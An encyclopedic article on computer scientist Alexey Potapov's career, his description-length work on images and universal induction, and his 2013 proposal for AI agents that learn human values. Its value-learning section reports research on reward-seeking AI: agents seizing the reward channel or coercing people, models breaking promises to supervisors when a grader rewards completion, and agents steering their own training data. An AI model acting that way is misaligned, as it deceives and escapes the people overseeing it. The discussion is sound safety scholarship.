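# Alexey Potapov's career and research, from ITMO University and AIDEUS to SingularityNET

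## Academic posts, AGI conferences and the move to SingularityNET

Alexey Potapov is a computer scientist from St. Petersburg. He started in computer vision, the field of extracting information from images, and ran a laboratory at an optics institute for most of a decade. From about 2012 he also published on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2018 he joined SingularityNET, an organisation that runs a blockchain-based market for AI services and does AGI research under Ben Goertzel. His technical work includes a rule for choosing short descriptions of images, a design for an agent that adopts the values of others, and a programming language called MeTTa.

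A machine with AGI could learn and solve problems across many domains. The organisers of the AGI Conference, the field's yearly meeting, present AGI as a return to the aims of AI's founders in the mid-twentieth century. They say most researchers found thinking machines too hard to build and settled for "narrow AI", meaning systems for tightly limited tasks. Large companies have since taken up the term AGI. When Potapov entered the field, it was a small circle with its own conference and its own arguments, well apart from mainstream machine learning. Even in 2020 the conference received only 60 submissions, while the big machine-learning conferences each received thousands.

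### Degrees, the Vavilov laboratory and teaching

Potapov took his first degree, in astronomy and mathematics, at St. Petersburg State University in 2002. He received a PhD from the Vavilov State Optical Institute in 2005 and a D.Sc., the higher of Russia's two doctorates, from ITMO University in 2008. These years come from Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Alexey S. Potapov*, a biography written while he still ran the Vavilov laboratory. The fullest list of his posts is in The Org's *Alexey Potapov*, an undated profile on a site of company staff charts. The subjects of the doctorates differ slightly between the two sources (the PhD is in "optoelectronic systems" in one and "computer vision" in the other), but the institutions are the same.

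Potapov headed the Vavilov laboratory, called the Laboratory of Learnable Image Analysis Systems, from 2005, the year of his PhD, until 2014. Some of its members had practical interests. Potapov contributed to Roboking Dual Eye, a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera, and holds several patents.

Image segmentation is one problem Potapov's research addressed. A segmentation program divides a photograph into regions, such as a wall, a table and a cup, that it can describe more or less independently. It can always match the pixels more closely by adding regions, which can lead to what engineers call oversegmentation. A shadow across the table becomes a region, then the grain of the wood, and in the extreme case every pixel is its own region and the program has found no structure. In *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013)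 traced oversegmentation to the same cause as overfitting in machine learning: the program lacks a sound rule for how likely each candidate description is before it processes the picture. Developers usually compensate with a coding scheme designed by hand for each task, but the program then cannot learn any regularity the designer left out. Potapov intended his representational minimum description length principle to provide a common measure for judging such schemes, and eventually to let machines learn them.

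The earliest paper listed in *Alexey Potapov* on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, applied this principle in 2009 to optical coherence tomography, a technique that uses reflected light to picture the layers beneath a surface. His co-author was Igor Gurov, an optics specialist who headed ITMO University's department of Computer Photonics and Videomatics, according to the university's *Igor Gurov*. Potapov also taught in that department. He published a paper in 2011 on matching features in images to work out the motion of several bodies at once, and another in 2013 on inpainting, the filling of gaps in a picture. dblp covers only part of this early work, omitting, for instance, his 2007 article on machine vision in the *Journal of Optical Technology*. It lists about fifty items in total, while a biography from around 2020 credits him with more than a hundred papers and several books.

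That later biography, Underline's *Alexey Potapov*, went with his talk at the AGI conference of 2020, and it disagrees with The Org about his teaching:

| Post | The Org | Underline |
|---|---|---|
| ITMO University | associate professor 2006–2009, professor 2010 to October 2019 | teaching "as a professor" since 2007 |
| St. Petersburg State University | professor, September 2013 to July 2018 | teaching, 2013 to 2017 |
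| SingularityNET | Chief AGI Officer since March 2018 | head of AGI Lab |

The longer version of Potapov's ITMO career is more plausible. A full professorship in Russia normally requires a D.Sc., which he did not have until 2008, so he is more likely to have become a professor in 2010 than in 2007. Underline's sentence probably combines two posts. Both dates for St. Petersburg State University may be right, if he taught his last course in 2017 and his contract ran to the end of the academic year. Neither university has published dates that would resolve the discrepancies. He taught computer vision, machine learning, cognitive robotics and artificial general intelligence, which was an unusual subject for a university course at the time.

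### AIDEUS and a divided field

Potapov's AGI research first appeared under the name AIDEUS. The earliest known use of the name is in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a September 2012 paper by Potapov, Sergey Rodionov, Andrew Myasnikov and Galymzhan Begimov, all listed with AIDEUS addresses. It is uncertain whether the group existed before then or had other members. The Lifeboat Foundation lists Potapov as AIDEUS's principal investigator and gives the group's aim as creating "(safe) AGI".

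Rodionov, Potapov's closest collaborator, also had a post at the Laboratoire d'Astrophysique de Marseille, an astrophysics laboratory of Aix-Marseille University and the French research agency CNRS. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013), which proposed the pair's value-learning agent, lists this affiliation.

The 2012 paper shows how AGI research looked to people working in it. Builders of cognitive architectures joined separate modules for perception, memory, attention and planning into one system, often modelled on the human brain. A few theorists instead studied universal intelligence. Their best-known design is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs every program that fits its history and picks the action with the highest expected reward, though no computer can run it. Potapov and his colleagues placed the two camps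 at opposite ends of a spectrum. In their view, the architectures were efficient but could learn only certain kinds of regularity, while the universal agents could learn anything computable but needed resources that nobody will ever have. They conceded to critics that chess would be very easy with infinite computing power, and that playing it that way would hardly count as being smart.

Their boldest claim was that no combination of limited modules will produce a universal intelligence. They argued by analogy with the history of computing. Before the universal machine, each automaton carried out a single procedure, and the computer came from a new mathematical idea about machines in general. But the analogy also counts against their claim, since a computer is made of logic gates, none of which is universal. The argument does support a weaker point, that a system will not turn out to be universal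 by luck if its designers never aimed for that.

Potapov and colleagues proposed starting from a universal agent and speeding it up by adding perception, memory, attention and other cognitive functions. These would act as a "cognitive bias", meaning prior information and search shortcuts suited to our world, which make some hypotheses easier to reach without ruling any out. Memory, for example, would save the agent from rebuilding its whole model of the environment at every moment, and attention would direct its computing effort to the most important parts of a scene. The paper outlines a research programme and reports no experiments, and Potapov and colleagues admitted that systematic work of this kind hardly existed yet. They also mentioned the opposite route, starting with a cognitive architecture and making it universal. They did not pursue it in 2012, but Potapov later came much closer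 to it.

The known funding came from the Russian state. *Universal Empathy* acknowledges support from the Ministry of Education and Science and a grant from the President's grant council. The grant's code, MD, belongs to a programme for young holders of the D.Sc., so the grant probably went to Potapov personally. AIDEUS may never have had its own budget.

The AIDEUS name appeared in print for about four years. The organisers of AGI 2015 still listed Potapov under "AIDEUS and ITMO University", according to the AGI Conference's *Committees* page. By May 2016, he listed only his two universities as affiliations on a paper, though his e-mail address still included AIDEUS. He and Rodionov were still publishing together in 2020.

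### The AGI conferences

The Artificial General Intelligence Society organises the conference series and dates the first meeting to 2006, although the numbered conferences begin in 2008. Potapov published his first two papers there in 2012 and had at least one at every conference from then until 2022, fifteen in all according to dblp. Their subjects follow his changing interests fairly closely. The first few concern universal induction, the theory of learning any computable regularity from data. Probabilistic programming becomes the main subject in 2015 and 2016, and most of the papers after 2018 are attempts to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

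He also co-edited five volumes of proceedings, each time with Goertzel:

| Conference | Place and dates in the proceedings | Other editors |
|---|---|---|
| AGI 2015 | Berlin, 22–25 July | Jordi Bieger, Ben Goertzel |
| AGI 2017 | Melbourne, 15–18 August | Tom Everitt, Ben Goertzel |
| AGI 2020 | St. Petersburg, 16–19 September | Ben Goertzel, Aleksandr Panov, Roman Yampolskiy |
| AGI 2021 | Palo Alto, 15–18 October | Ben Goertzel, Matthew Iklé |
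| AGI 2022 | Seattle, 19–22 August | Ben Goertzel, Matthew Iklé, Denis Ponomaryov |

The entry for 2020 needs a correction, or at least a warning, because Covid-19 disrupted the meeting planned for St. Petersburg from 23 to 26 June. EasyChair's call for papers, *AGI-20*, lists Potapov as one of three chairs of the programme committee and one of two members of the organising committee, the other being Sergey Shalyapin of SingularityNET. According to the AGI Conference's *Venue* page, the organisers moved the June meeting online, made it free, and postponed the gathering in St. Petersburg "preliminarily" to September, with the final dates to depend on the pandemic.

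The online AGI Conference took place in June with a full programme of keynotes, paper sessions, posters and prizes, and its *Schedule* links to the recordings. Potapov spoke in a session on measuring intelligence, where his group's paper proposed elementary-school olympiad mathematics problems as a test for AGI. Two days later he joined a panel for a wider audience on the paths from current AI to AGI.

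The evidence for the September meeting is much weaker. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Panov and colleagues, 2020) describes a conference "held" online in June and in person in September, but it is dated May 2020, before either event. Library catalogues also place the conference in St. Petersburg that September, though they may only be repeating the date on the cover. There are recordings of the June meeting but no programme or report of a September one, so AGI 2020 is best treated as an online conference. A 2021 article from the Russian International Affairs Council said AGI 2022 was expected to take place in St. Petersburg, but the proceedings place it in Seattle.

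### SingularityNET

Potapov's ideas had moved towards Goertzel's before he joined SingularityNET. Potapov (2016), *A Step from Probabilistic Programming to Cognitive Architectures*, a short paper from May of that year, considers programming languages in which one writes a program with random choices, adds a condition, and leaves the system to find choices that meet it. His example asks for a whole number from 0 to 9 that makes 10 when added to 5. A basic language of this kind draws numbers until one fits. A more advanced one can work backwards from the condition, but only in easy cases. Potapov wanted the system to use knowledge of arithmetic. If it has the rule that A + B = C is equivalent to A = C − B, and can match the problem against that rule, it can find the number by subtraction instead of search.

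OpenCog, the open-source AGI framework that Goertzel led, already had this sort of matching, and Potapov named adopting it as his next step. He left open the hard question of what should guide the system in choosing which rule to apply. Even so, this was a real shift from 2012. He still sought universality, but he now looked to a cognitive architecture for the knowledge that would make it feasible.

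He joined SingularityNET in March 2018, if The Org's date is right, and kept his ITMO professorship until October 2019. Some of his St. Petersburg colleagues also worked for both organizations. Maxim Peterson and Oleg Scherbakov, his co-authors since 2011 and 2013 respectively, are listed under SingularityNET in the call for AGI 2020 and under ITMO University in the printed proceedings. He also continued to work on computer vision. *GoodPoint*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Anatoly Belikov, presents a way to train a network without labelled examples to find and describe keypoints, the distinctive spots a program uses to match two images of the same scene. His main job became OpenCog Hyperon, the redesign of OpenCog, and its language MeTTa.

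His title in the early years is unclear. He was "head of AGI Lab" in the 2020 biography. By April 2024, when he spoke in Rio de Janeiro, he was chief AGI officer, according to Web Summit's *It is inevitable that AGI will be a sentient being* (2024). The Org's profile probably applies the later title to the whole period since he was hired, though he may have held both at once. He is still publishing, and rankdblp's *Alexey Potapov* lists a paper at AGI 2025 with Vita Potapova and another from 2026 with Oleg Shcherbakov and Ivan Kravchenko. Neither entry shows whether he was still chief AGI officer in late 2026.

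## Describing data briefly: from image analysis to universal induction

Potapov's vision work and his AGI research share the idea that the best explanation of some data is its shortest description. In image segmentation, each extra region needs a border, which takes bits to describe. A border around a shadow is therefore worth drawing only if it shortens the description of the pixels inside by more bits than it adds. The same rule gives a general theory of learning when it is applied to everything a machine has observed.

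### Shortest programs and practical codes

The length of a description depends on the language, so the theory fixes one by choosing a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, with programs written as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other.

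Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, turns this into a method of prediction. It uses every program whose output fits the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^−l(p), where l(p) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another therefore has about a thousandth of the weight. The method predicts what comes next by combining the programs' outputs according to these weights. Some program can produce any given computable pattern, so the method can eventually learn any of them. But Potapov and Rodionov noted in their AGI 2012 paper on representation that a learner without any prior bias may need an enormous amount of data before the choice of machine stops affecting its predictions.

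No program can compute K(x) or Solomonoff's weighted sum in general. Finding K(x) means running all the shorter programs, and some of these never stop. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them, so a short program that is still running might yet print x. A time limit makes the search possible, but it still takes a lot of computation. The best-known version, Leonid Levin's, takes time proportional to 2^l(p) times the running time of p, the program it finds. For a program of only 100 bits, 2^l(p) is about 10^30.

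The minimum description length (MDL) principle is the practical substitute. It dates from a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a survey co-written by Peter Grünwald. Under MDL, the best model is the one that minimises the combined length of the model and the data encoded with its help. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a line. A curve with ten coefficients can pass through all of them exactly, but a line needs only two coefficients and a short list of small errors, so it usually gives a shorter total description.

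MDL follows from Kolmogorov complexity when the shortest program is split into a regular part, the model, and a random part, the noise. Engineers make it computable by using hand-designed codes, so practical MDL is not universal. For example, a program that uses a code for polynomials cannot identify a sequence as the prime numbers, however much data it has.

### One program for many images

Image-analysis programs usually process pictures one at a time, which creates a problem for the theory. Photographs of the same kind of object have much in common, so K(f₁f₂…fₙ), the complexity of the whole collection, is usually far below the sum of the separate complexities K(fᵢ). A program that describes each picture from scratch repeats the shared information in every description.

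Potapov's representational MDL (RMDL) takes the shared part out and pays for it once. It looks for a program S, together with a short description qᵢ of each image, such that U(Sqᵢ) = fᵢ. In other words, S reconstructs each image from its description. The best S is the one that minimises

l(S) + l(q₁) + l(q₂) + … + l(qₙ).

Potapov calls S a representation, after David Marr's informal use of the word in vision research. With S fixed, ordinary MDL selects the best description of each image.

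Suppose, for illustration, that each image takes 10,000 bits to describe alone, and that a 50,000-bit S reduces this to 2,000 bits. Six images take 60,000 bits separately and 62,000 with S, so S saves bits only from the seventh image on (64,000 against 70,000). For 1,000 images, the total falls from 10 million bits to 2.05 million. Under the formula, two trivial choices of S save nothing. An S that merely copies its input is very short, but each description is then as long as the image. An S that stores all 1,000 images needs only a ten-bit index to pick one out, but is itself 10 million bits long.

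Potapov (2008), in *Comparative analysis of structural representations of images*, used the principle to compare ways of describing ordinary pictures. A year later came a test on the tomography images of living tissue mentioned earlier. Gurov and Potapov (2009), in *Investigation of OCT Images Descriptions on the Base of Representational MDL Principle*, compared three representations, with these results for two images of cervical tissue:

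| Representation | Image 1, bits | Image 2, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels, one brightness distribution for the whole image | 212,204 | 231,201 |
| Separate regions, each with its own brightness distribution | 184,672 | 212,268 |
| Separate regions, each with a steady change of brightness across it | 175,096 | 207,864 |

Their program started with many small regions and kept merging whichever pair shortened the description most. Over 20 images, dividing the picture into regions shortened the description by an average factor of 1.10, and allowing for steady changes of brightness shortened it by a further factor of 1.03. The second gain has a physical explanation, since tissue absorbs light and a layer therefore looks darker with depth. A program that models each region as uniformly bright may split one layer into several. The regions found were mostly horizontal, as one would expect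 in layered tissue, although nobody had programmed it to favor horizontal regions.

Gurov and Potapov left l(S) out of the totals, arguing that the three programs were of similar length. This is probably harmless, because the third representation saves at least 4,400 bits per image over the second in the five images with published figures, and a few extra lines of code would not cancel that saving over 20 images. A bigger limitation is that they judged the regions by eye and designed all three representations themselves. The experiment supports RMDL as a way to score representations, but it did not test whether a machine could find one.

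### Stacking representations

Even with a good S, the descriptions of neighbouring pieces still have something in common, so Potapov and Rodionov treated the descriptions as new data. For example, a first representation might describe pixels as edges, a second might describe the edges as outlines, and a third might describe the outlines as objects. At each step the program sets the noise aside and passes only the regular part upwards. The total description length is the length of the noise from every level plus the length of the model at the top.

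Ideally, a program would choose the models at all levels together, but that search takes too much computation. Working upwards one level at a time takes less, but is more prone to error. In handwriting, for example, the shortest description of a mark may be the letter "d", even though the word makes sense only if the mark is "cl". To address this, Potapov and Rodionov kept several candidates at each level and let candidates on different levels strengthen or weaken one another. They took the idea from adaptive resonance theory, Stephen Grossberg's model of the brain, and measured the support by total description length.

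### What a universal agent lacks

The 2012 paper on cognitive bias applied the same thinking to a whole agent. Potapov and colleagues started from an "ideal minimal intelligence", a universal agent that can also improve its own program. Its clearest gap was in perception. An image of a few million bits allows far more than 10^100,000 possible models, so the agent needs RMDL-type representations to narrow them down. Planning has a similar difficulty. People plan in large steps such as "open the door" and leave the muscle movements for later, but nobody had a mathematical criterion for choosing such steps.

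Faster computers would not be enough, because an agent without bias would also have to perform too many actions in the real world before it learned how to improve itself. It might have to repeat all of evolution. Potapov and colleagues conceded that the bias would be so large that the universal core might be almost invisible beneath it. The additions would do most of the practical work, and RMDL was the main one they had worked out mathematically.

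In their 2012 paper on representation, Potapov and Rodionov estimated how much this shrinks the search for an agent like AIXI. If the agent searches for S and all the descriptions as one long program, the number of candidates is 2^l(S) multiplied by the product of the 2^l(qᵢ) terms. If it can search for each description separately, the number is 2^l(S) multiplied by the sum of those terms. With a 30-bit S and ten 20-bit descriptions (again invented figures), the number falls from about 10^69 to about 10^16, which a large computer could handle.

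However, the factor 2^l(S) remains. For the 50,000-bit S of the earlier example, it has more than 15,000 digits. Each 2,000-bit description is also far too long to find by exhaustive search. Decomposing the data also usually makes the total description longer than the best joint one. Potapov and Rodionov admitted that "representations trade computational complexity for algorithmic complexity", and that RMDL counts only bits, not running time. They proposed a later version based on Levin complexity, which counts both.

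### Experiments with combinators

In *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013), Potapov and Rodionov also tested universal induction on a very small scale, by looking for short programs that print given strings of zeros and ones. They used combinatory logic, a minimal language in which a few symbols called combinators rearrange whatever follows them. For example, K x y becomes x, and S x y z becomes x z (y z), so the five symbols S10(01) expand to 101001. (These letters are unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity and the representation S.) S and K alone can express any computable function, but additional combinators make some programs much shorter.

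The search used genetic programming, a method modelled on evolution. It maintained a population of 2,000 programs and produced 4,000 candidates per generation by swapping parts of programs and making random changes. It then kept the programs that best combined shortness with accuracy, and repeated this process, usually for up to 500 generations.

In only about 27% of runs on a string of up to 80 zeros, the search using the combinators S and K found a program that prints zeros forever. With four more combinators, it found such a program on every run within a few tens of generations, though for a shorter string of zeros. For the string 0101…, a combinator that repeats its argument shortened the search to one or two generations.

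A harder string consisted of a random 25-bit block followed by the first 20 bits of the same block. With only S and K, the search always found an exact program, which usually predicted the missing five bits. The four extra combinators reduced the success rate to about 60%. The repeating combinator was worse still, because very short programs that printed the wrong pattern took over the population. When the string contained ones separated by lengthening runs of zeros, fewer than 20% of runs produced an exact program, and none of those programs continued the pattern correctly.

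Genetic programming solved some tasks that exhaustive search could not solve in reasonable time, and the reverse never occurred. But even at this size, the best language depended on both the task and the search method. Potapov and Rodionov concluded that a system would have to adapt its language as it learned, and they left automating that step for later.

### Replacing search with a specialised program

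Potapov and Rodionov next applied specialisation, a technique from compilers, to RMDL in *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization*, a paper in the AGI 2014 proceedings edited by Goertzel and colleagues. A program that raises x to the power n needs a loop, but if n is always 2, a specialiser can replace the loop with x times x. In RMDL, for a fixed decoder S, the general method tries one description after another until S turns one of them into the image. An ideal specialiser would convert this search into an encoder S′ that computes the description directly.

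Nobody had such a specialiser, so they searched for the encoder and decoder together. The search effort becomes 2^l(S) × 2^l(S′), which is lower whenever the encoder is shorter than the descriptions it replaces. This is often true of noisy data, because its descriptions are long even when the rule is simple.

They compared the two methods on sets of short strings, again using combinators and genetic programming. One set was the string 11100101 repeated ten times. The search for descriptions one by one got stuck with half the string in S and half in each description, because moving one more bit into S would have spoiled all ten descriptions. The paired search avoided this by changing only the encoder. It also found the rule for six-digit palindromes such as 159951, where the older method failed completely. Both methods succeeded on strings made of two identical halves in only a quarter of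 runs. The paired search failed on many other simple patterns, especially in strings of varying length. Once it had an encoder, it could describe new strings of the same kind without searching, but Potapov and Rodionov said that constructing the representations remained the most difficult problem.

In *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization*, Potapov and Rodionov (2018) tried a compromise, training a neural network to guide a genetic algorithm's search by producing better candidates. On systems of five linear equations, a network that had to give the answer directly did badly. The guided search needed only a few generations, far fewer than an ordinary genetic algorithm, though its final answers were slightly less precise. But the networks worked poorly outside the range of their training examples. They had memorised and interpolated solutions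 instead of learning a rule such as division.

### Probabilistic programs and the cost of finding S

Probabilistic programming offered a more convenient way to write down S. The program is the representation, and the random choices that make it reproduce an image are the description of that image. In *Optimization Framework with Minimum Description Length Principle for Probabilistic Programming*, Potapov, Batishcheva and Rodionov (2015) wrote a short program that draws circles of random size and position, and had the system match its drawings to microscope pictures of red blood cells. If accuracy were the only goal, the system could keep adding circles to fit stray pixels, so they penalized each random choice according to how improbable it was.

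The method worked well. In one fragment, the total length fell from 13,131 bits with three circles to 12,687 with four, then rose to 12,689 with five. Analysing a full picture took 5 to 30 seconds. This is probably the most practical result in this line of work, although a person had chosen in advance to model blood cells as circles.

RMDL therefore moves most of the search effort into finding S. This can still be worthwhile, since one long search may serve millions of later images. In the practical examples, however, people found S by hand, and where the machine found it, the strings were tiny. No outside group appears to have tested RMDL directly. The nearest comparison is a benchmark that Arthur Franz presented at AGI 2015, built from every Turing machine with two or three states. His method compressed all the sequences from the two-state machines and 80% of those from the three-state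 ones. This test was more systematic than the hand-picked strings, but the programs it required were just as small.

By 2016 Potapov no longer expected to find a general shortcut. He argued that a specialiser that worked efficiently on every program would have to be an expert in program analysis, and would already amount to a mature AGI. The system would have to learn that expertise, which is why he turned to OpenCog. In 2018 he gave a talk in Moscow titled *Universality and efficient inference*, whose subtitle described the problem as "a stumbling block of all approaches to AGI".

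## Learning values instead of maximising rewards

In their 2013 paper on universal empathy, Potapov and Rodionov also proposed using representations for AI safety. They suggested attaching values to the states of the world that a representation describes. The agent would learn these values from people and act on them instead of maximising its own score.

### Why rewards make a poor goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, often by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, these estimates are only a means of getting more reward.

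Hutter's AIXI is a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. It gives each program q that fits its history the weight 2^−l(q), as in Solomonoff induction. For every possible plan p, AIXI works out V(p, q), the total reward the plan would earn if q were the real environment. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest value of

Σ 2^−l(q) V(p, q),

where the sum runs over all the programs q. AIXI can learn any computable environment, but its designer has to choose the reward in advance.

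Potapov and Rodionov argued that no choice of reward would be safe. A newborn agent has no concepts that match goals such as survival or human happiness, so a designer cannot simply write those goals in. Pain and pleasure, which they call somatic rewards, are easier to build in but do not guarantee good behaviour. Even a reward for curiosity could lead an agent to take resources that people need.

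People could instead watch the agent and send it "true" rewards when it behaves well. But an agent that wants high rewards may take control of the channel that delivers them, or force people to send them. If it counts smiles as rewards, it may force people to smile. The paper therefore concludes that "rewards should not be valuable themselves". The agent should treat them as evidence about which states of the world are good, and pursue those states. Similarly, a child whose parents praise sharing may come to want other children to be happy, even when no one is there to give praise.

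AIXI cannot make this step, because its programs need not contain an identifiable part that represents a happy child. RMDL supplies such parts, because it gives each piece of the agent's history a short description, which can serve as a state with a value attached. The agent then builds more abstract levels on top, while the values on the lower levels stay fixed and guide how it learns new ones. In time the teachers can stop sending rewards. If the agent misbehaves, they can put it in a situation it already dislikes, as parents do.

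Bill Hibbard had proposed that an agent first safely learn a model of the world, including people's values, and only then act on it. Potapov and Rodionov objected that the first stage would never end, since new people with unknown values keep being born. In their plan, the agent's knowledge, abilities and values grow together. They did not consider this dangerous, because an infant AGI would not know enough about the world to form a dangerous goal.

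### The teaching experiment

They tested the teaching idea in a small artificial world with a starting state and ten levels of five states each. The agent moves one level at a time and returns to the start after the tenth, so a circuit takes 11 actions. It gets a random somatic reward between 0 and 1 for every move. One state on the last level has a "bad" action as its only way out. The agent gets a "social reward" of −100 from its teachers for taking that action and 0 for any other.

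The agent learned with SARSA, a standard method that adjusts Q(s, a) after each step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action. At first it received both kinds of reward. The experimenters then stored its estimates as Q′, turned off the social rewards and reshuffled the somatic ones, so that the agent had to learn its way around again. From then on, it learned from

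r + (1 − γ)γₘQ′(s, a),

where r is the new somatic reward, γ is the discount factor and γₘ sets the weight of the old lessons. Q′ is already a sum of many future rewards, so adding all of it at every step would count them repeatedly. The factor 1 − γ corrects for this.

The table gives the percentage of "bad states" for each kind of agent, with the average reward per action in brackets. The average includes the social penalty even when the agent no longer received it.

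| World | Social rewards continue | Social rewards stop, ordinary learning | Social rewards stop, Q′ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has a fixed result | 2.1% (0.48) | 30.2% (0.0) | 2.1% (0.43) |
| Each action has two possible results | 9.2% (0.073) | 78.4% (−1.14) | 8.9% (0.076) |
| Two equally likely results, in neighbouring states | 3.1% (0.16) | 60.0% (−0.85) | 2.1% (0.17) |

The paper does not define these percentages, and neither obvious reading fits the results. They cannot be shares of all actions, because at most one action in 11 (9.1%) can be bad. They cannot be shares of circuits either, because if 30.2% of circuits included the bad action, the penalty would average about −2.7 per action. Somatic rewards could then raise the average reward to −1.7 at most, but the reported average is 0.0. The average rewards are easier to interpret. In the second world, −1.14 is roughly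 what an agent would get if it had no preference among the five end states and so ended one circuit in five in the bad one. On either measure, the agent with Q′ did about as well as the one that still received the penalty.

Potapov and Rodionov admitted this was partly to be expected. The states and the routes between them stayed the same, so Q′ worked as a list of warnings about particular actions in particular places. The agent never had to recognise a familiar danger in a new form, which is the hard part of learning values. It also learned that the bad action was bad by taking it, which is acceptable when the harm is as minor as a broken cup but not when it is serious and irreversible.

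### Inferring what another agent wants

Permanently controlling an AGI's values could be difficult, so Potapov and Rodionov also wanted the AGI to work out other agents' values for itself. AIXI might discover that its world contains people, but it would use their values only to predict their behaviour. The proposed agent divides its model of the world into an environment and N other agents, each with its own program and history of observations and actions. If other agents exist, this division usually makes a good model shorter and so easier to learn. Setting N to zero gives ordinary AIXI, so the agent can still learn about a world without others.

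They called this built-in assumption an "ethical bias". The name slightly overstates how ethical the assumption is, since an accurate model of what people want would also help a con artist. The ethics comes from a separate step, in which the agent adopts the values it has inferred.

The next experiment tested whether an agent could detect the presence of another. Two agents acted at once, and the next state depended on both of their actions. Potapov and Rodionov calculated how many bits it would take to describe the first agent's record of states and rewards, with and without a second agent in the model. The one-agent model is small, but it treats the other agent's choices as random, which adds bits to the description at every step. The two-agent model needs a larger table of transitions, a table of the second agent's rewards, a learning algorithm of several tens of bytes and a list of the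 random moves. Its description was longer at first but much shorter by the end.

That was not certain in advance, because a second agent looks like part of the environment once its habits are fixed. But the experimenters wrote the two-agent model themselves and did not compare it with models that assigned the second agent the wrong values. The record contained enough evidence of a second agent, but nobody tested whether an agent could find that evidence.

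In the last experiment, the first agent used a simple rule to infer the second agent's values. It repeated one action in a given state for some time, counted how often that state came up, and then did the same with other actions. If the state came up more often with one action than with another, the second agent probably preferred that action, and the first agent added this estimate to its own reward. For example, if a person comes to a door more often when a robot holds it open than when the robot blocks it, the robot can infer that the person wants it held open.

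The second agent earned the least reward when the first pursued only its own somatic rewards. When the first used inferred values, the second earned almost as much as when the first received the second's rewards directly. This result is more interesting than that of the teaching experiment because nobody labelled any action as good or bad, and the first agent did not need to see what the second was doing. The first agent earned less itself, which Potapov and Rodionov considered acceptable.

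However, how often something happens is a crude guide to whether people want it. A sick person may go to hospital every week without liking it, and a wedding can matter a lot even though it happens once. The robot also has to block the door for a while before it can learn that people object.

### Infant agents and imperfect teachers

The idea that an infant AGI cannot form dangerous goals is plausible for a system that starts with no knowledge and learns slowly. But today's language models have already learned a great deal about the world, including how developers train AI, by the time reinforcement learning starts.

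In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. In one set, the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave the models a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

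This supports the 2013 paper's first premise, that an agent may pursue the reward instead of what its teachers intended. But it counts against the solution Potapov and Rodionov proposed, which was for the agent to find the hidden factors behind its rewards and value those. The grader's approval is one such factor, and it predicts the reward better than human welfare does. Højmark and colleagues pointed out that a model that pursues approval behaves identically to one that pursues its developers' goals whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The teachers may therefore be unable to tell which value the agent has learned.

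According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an AGI that is still learning its reward function may also have an incentive to influence its training data so that it ends up with goals that are easy to satisfy. Ending the training after a fixed period, as in the teaching experiment, limits this, but it also prevents the teachers from correcting their mistakes. Two results in the review favour learning by watching what several people do. Cross-checking data between sources greatly reduces the incentive, and data about human actions is much safer than data about rewards, though it also has worrying failure modes.

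The inference scheme also depends on whom the agent watches. Potapov and Rodionov assumed, as a first step, that the other agents are universal intelligences with perfect values. But real people make mistakes and want incompatible things. An agent that empathised with everyone would adopt a thief's wishes along with the victim's.

The agent must also keep its values when its understanding of the world changes. Potapov and Rodionov fixed the lower levels of the representation and added new ones on top because they saw that rewriting it would break the links between its states and their values. This works as long as new knowledge only adds to the old. But a care robot that has learned to value a state it recognises as "the patient is calm" might later discover that this state covers both contented and heavily sedated patients. It would then have to split the state and decide which part keeps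 the value. Neither the teaching experiment nor the one on inferred values included such a change.

Human empathy is a doubtful model for universal empathy. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a forum post, explains empathy as a learned link between a few basic rewards and a rich model of the world, much as the 2013 paper would build it. According to the post, evolution often narrowed this capacity to exclude outsiders and rivals. Sensing another person's feelings also does not guarantee a kind response. A commenter on the post described being angry with someone and becoming angrier on noticing that the person was happy and calm.

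The 2013 paper seems to have received no detailed published reply, although others have worked on similar ideas. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an agent that imagines changing places with another agent and adds the value of that imagined state to its own. This is close to the golden rule and has the same weakness, since the other agent may not want what the first would want in its place. The agent in the 2013 paper tries to find out what the other wants. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2023), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, argued that machines need empathy to make moral decisions and that researchers often neglect it in favour of more deductive approaches.

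Potapov and Rodionov offered no proof that the method is safe, and said that none was possible for their way of teaching. They also left open what should count as an agent and how to combine the values of several agents. Their experiments avoided the second question by adding two agents' rewards. They wondered whether the best description of the universe might treat it as an agent. In that case an empathic AGI would adopt the universe's values, and they asked whether that would be safe.

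### The singularity and machine sentience

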